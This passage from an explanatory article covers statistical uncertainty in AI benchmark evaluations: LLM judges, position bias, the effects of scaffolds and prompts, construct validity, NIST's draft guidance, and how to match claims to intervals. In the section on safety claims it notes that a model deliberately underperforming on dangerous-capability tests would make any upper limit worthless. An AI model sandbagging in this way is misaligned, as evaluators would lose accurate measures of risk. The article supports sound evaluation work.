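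Those figures treat the judges as a sample, so the dispute over whether questions are fixed or sampled applies to judges too. If a benchmark's rules name one judge, P adds no sampling error to the score that judge would give. A paper can then report a real gain of 0.28 points, though another judge's scores might not show it. The figures also depend on which judges are in the sample, and one of the nine was deliberately weak. Anand measures reliability as the share of variance in systems' scores that reflects lasting differences between the systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, reliability with unlimited questions and one judge would be 0.60 if the judge came from the full panel and 0.80 if it came from the six current models.

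Asking judges which of two answers is better removed nearly all of this disagreement, but it introduced another bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

Repeated judging can also look more consistent than it is. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of an earlier reply in 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who treated those repeats as new judgments would have concluded that the judges' verdicts never varied. The same fault in an ordinary evaluation would make a model's within-question variance appear to be zero.

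Researchers often justify using an LLM judge by showing that it agrees closely with people on a small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that this isn't enough. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a very consistent judge leaves little noise, so even a slight bias towards one system becomes statistically significant. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, the method that failed on PRISM when sampling was biased, and his software requires at least 15 human grades.

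### Prompts, tools and time limits

The choice of scaffold can change a score far more than the choice of questions. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the same model came close to a perfect score with a custom adapter. The benchmark is probably ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for Astra. The gap of about 37 points between the two setups is several times wider than most of the margins of error discussed so far.

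In the physics study, each agent was a model plus a scaffold. Astra and DeepSeek's model ran in OpenAI's Codex, while Opus and GLM ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Chandra and colleagues note that other pairings might have done better. They set reasoning effort to the maximum for every model except Gemini, whose highest setting is "high", and stopped most tasks after eight hours. An interval computed by resampling only problems and runs treats all these choices as fixed.

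Whether evaluators should standardise such choices depends on the question they want to answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government AI institutes for outside evaluators, advises keeping scoring rules and graders the same for every model but allows more flexibility with prompts. Evaluators who want to find out what each model can do may need different prompts for different models, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little. They should record every change and its effect, and use fresh questions for the final score to avoid the winner's curse.

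Evaluators who want a margin of error that covers prompt wording can treat the wordings as a sample, as they can with questions. They test several reasonable wordings, estimate the variance between them and include it in the total variance. If they test only two or three wordings, listing each score may be more useful than reporting one wide interval.

### What the test measures

Measurement researchers say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Without construct validity, even a perfectly measured score can be about the wrong thing. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that relies on accuracy at answering mathematics problems. A margin of error for that accuracy doesn't include the uncertainty about how well it reflects mathematical reasoning.

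Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only part of a theoretical physicist's work. It starts after someone has built a theory, asked good questions of it and turned those questions into calculations. In the organisers' experience, agents were poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard, and the problems they proposed often focused on dull details. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions, but the 49 correct answers don't contradict them, because the test didn't require agents to propose new problems.

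No general formula exists for this kind of error. To estimate it, evaluators would have to compare scores with the outcome people care about, such as how much physicists' work improves when they use each agent. A comparison of only five agents would be very imprecise. Without a comparison, a reader can reasonably conclude that Astra is excellent at carrying out specified calculations, but has to judge its value as a researcher on other grounds.

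### How evaluators report uncertainty now

Anand also audited 628 papers. Only 17% to 20% stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once, and between 46% and 67% reported any kind of uncertainty. This is partly because of the software. According to Arawjo, the popular evaluation tools Weave and promptfoo don't quantify uncertainty.

Developers tend to lead with single scores. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Even a perfect score can leave uncertainty, since the 95% Wilson interval for 50 correct answers out of 50 is 92.9% to 100%.

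Even when developers and evaluators publish error bars, the bars may not be comparable. The Anthropic and Epoch AI bars described earlier appear to measure different kinds of uncertainty, so a reader comparing them could mistake a difference in method for a difference in precision.

### NIST's draft advice

NIST announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still referring readers to the initial public draft.

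The draft's practice on statistical analysis identifies two sources of variation that add together. In the variance of a score, the randomness in a model's answers is the W/(NR) term, and what Princeton University's comment calls the "hypothetical sampling of test items" is the B/N term. "Hypothetical" here means that the draw may never have happened. The draft also warns that an analysis may omit variation, random or systematic, due to prompt format or the conditions in which a task runs.

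The draft also recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and that they qualify their claims. Publishing results by question is probably more useful. If those results list repeated runs separately, readers can calculate either margin, compare two models question by question and recheck suspicious answers, whatever the evaluator chose to hold fixed.

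The draft guide treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They point out that of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. Someone deploying the predictable agent can route the tasks it fails elsewhere. This is a good reason to measure within-question variance even when more runs would barely shrink the population margin of error.

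### Four claims from one score

A reader who wants to use an agent needs to know more than its average accuracy. If a project needs 20 independent calculations to all be right, an agent with 98% accuracy succeeds 67% of the time. At 89.5%, the bottom of the Wilson interval, it succeeds 11% of the time. The consequences of mistakes matter too. The Princeton researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks, but too low for one that acts alone.

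For a claim about safety, the upper end of the interval matters most. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task. The one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 5.8% per attempt, and someone who can try 1,000 times would probably succeed even if the rate were only 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. The attempts also have to use prompts and tools about as good as a determined attacker's. If the model deliberately underperforms, any such limit is worthless.

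Some risk thresholds concern how much a model helps people, which a benchmark score doesn't measure directly. Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only other resources, such as an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence, announced a draft guide to evaluating uplift in November, with comments open until 22 February.

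| Claim | Target | Suitable interval | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scored higher on this test" | Difference in fixed-benchmark accuracy | Interval for the difference from repeated runs, with the questions held fixed | The answer key is right, and both models had comparable tools and limits |
| "Is better at this kind of task" | Difference in population accuracy | Paired interval that treats questions as a sample and clusters linked ones, with a small-sample method where needed | The selection of questions is ignorable, and neither model gained more from leaks or tuning |
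| "Will work in this deployment" | Success rate on the deployment's own tasks, with its own prompts and scaffold | Interval from a random sample of those tasks, or a prediction interval for the next batch | Future tasks resemble the sampled ones, the grader rewards what users need, and the failures are tolerable |
| "Stays below this risk threshold" | Highest success rate, or greatest uplift, that a capable attacker could obtain | One-sided upper limit | Testers got close to the model's best performance, the model didn't hold back, and the test covers the main routes to harm |
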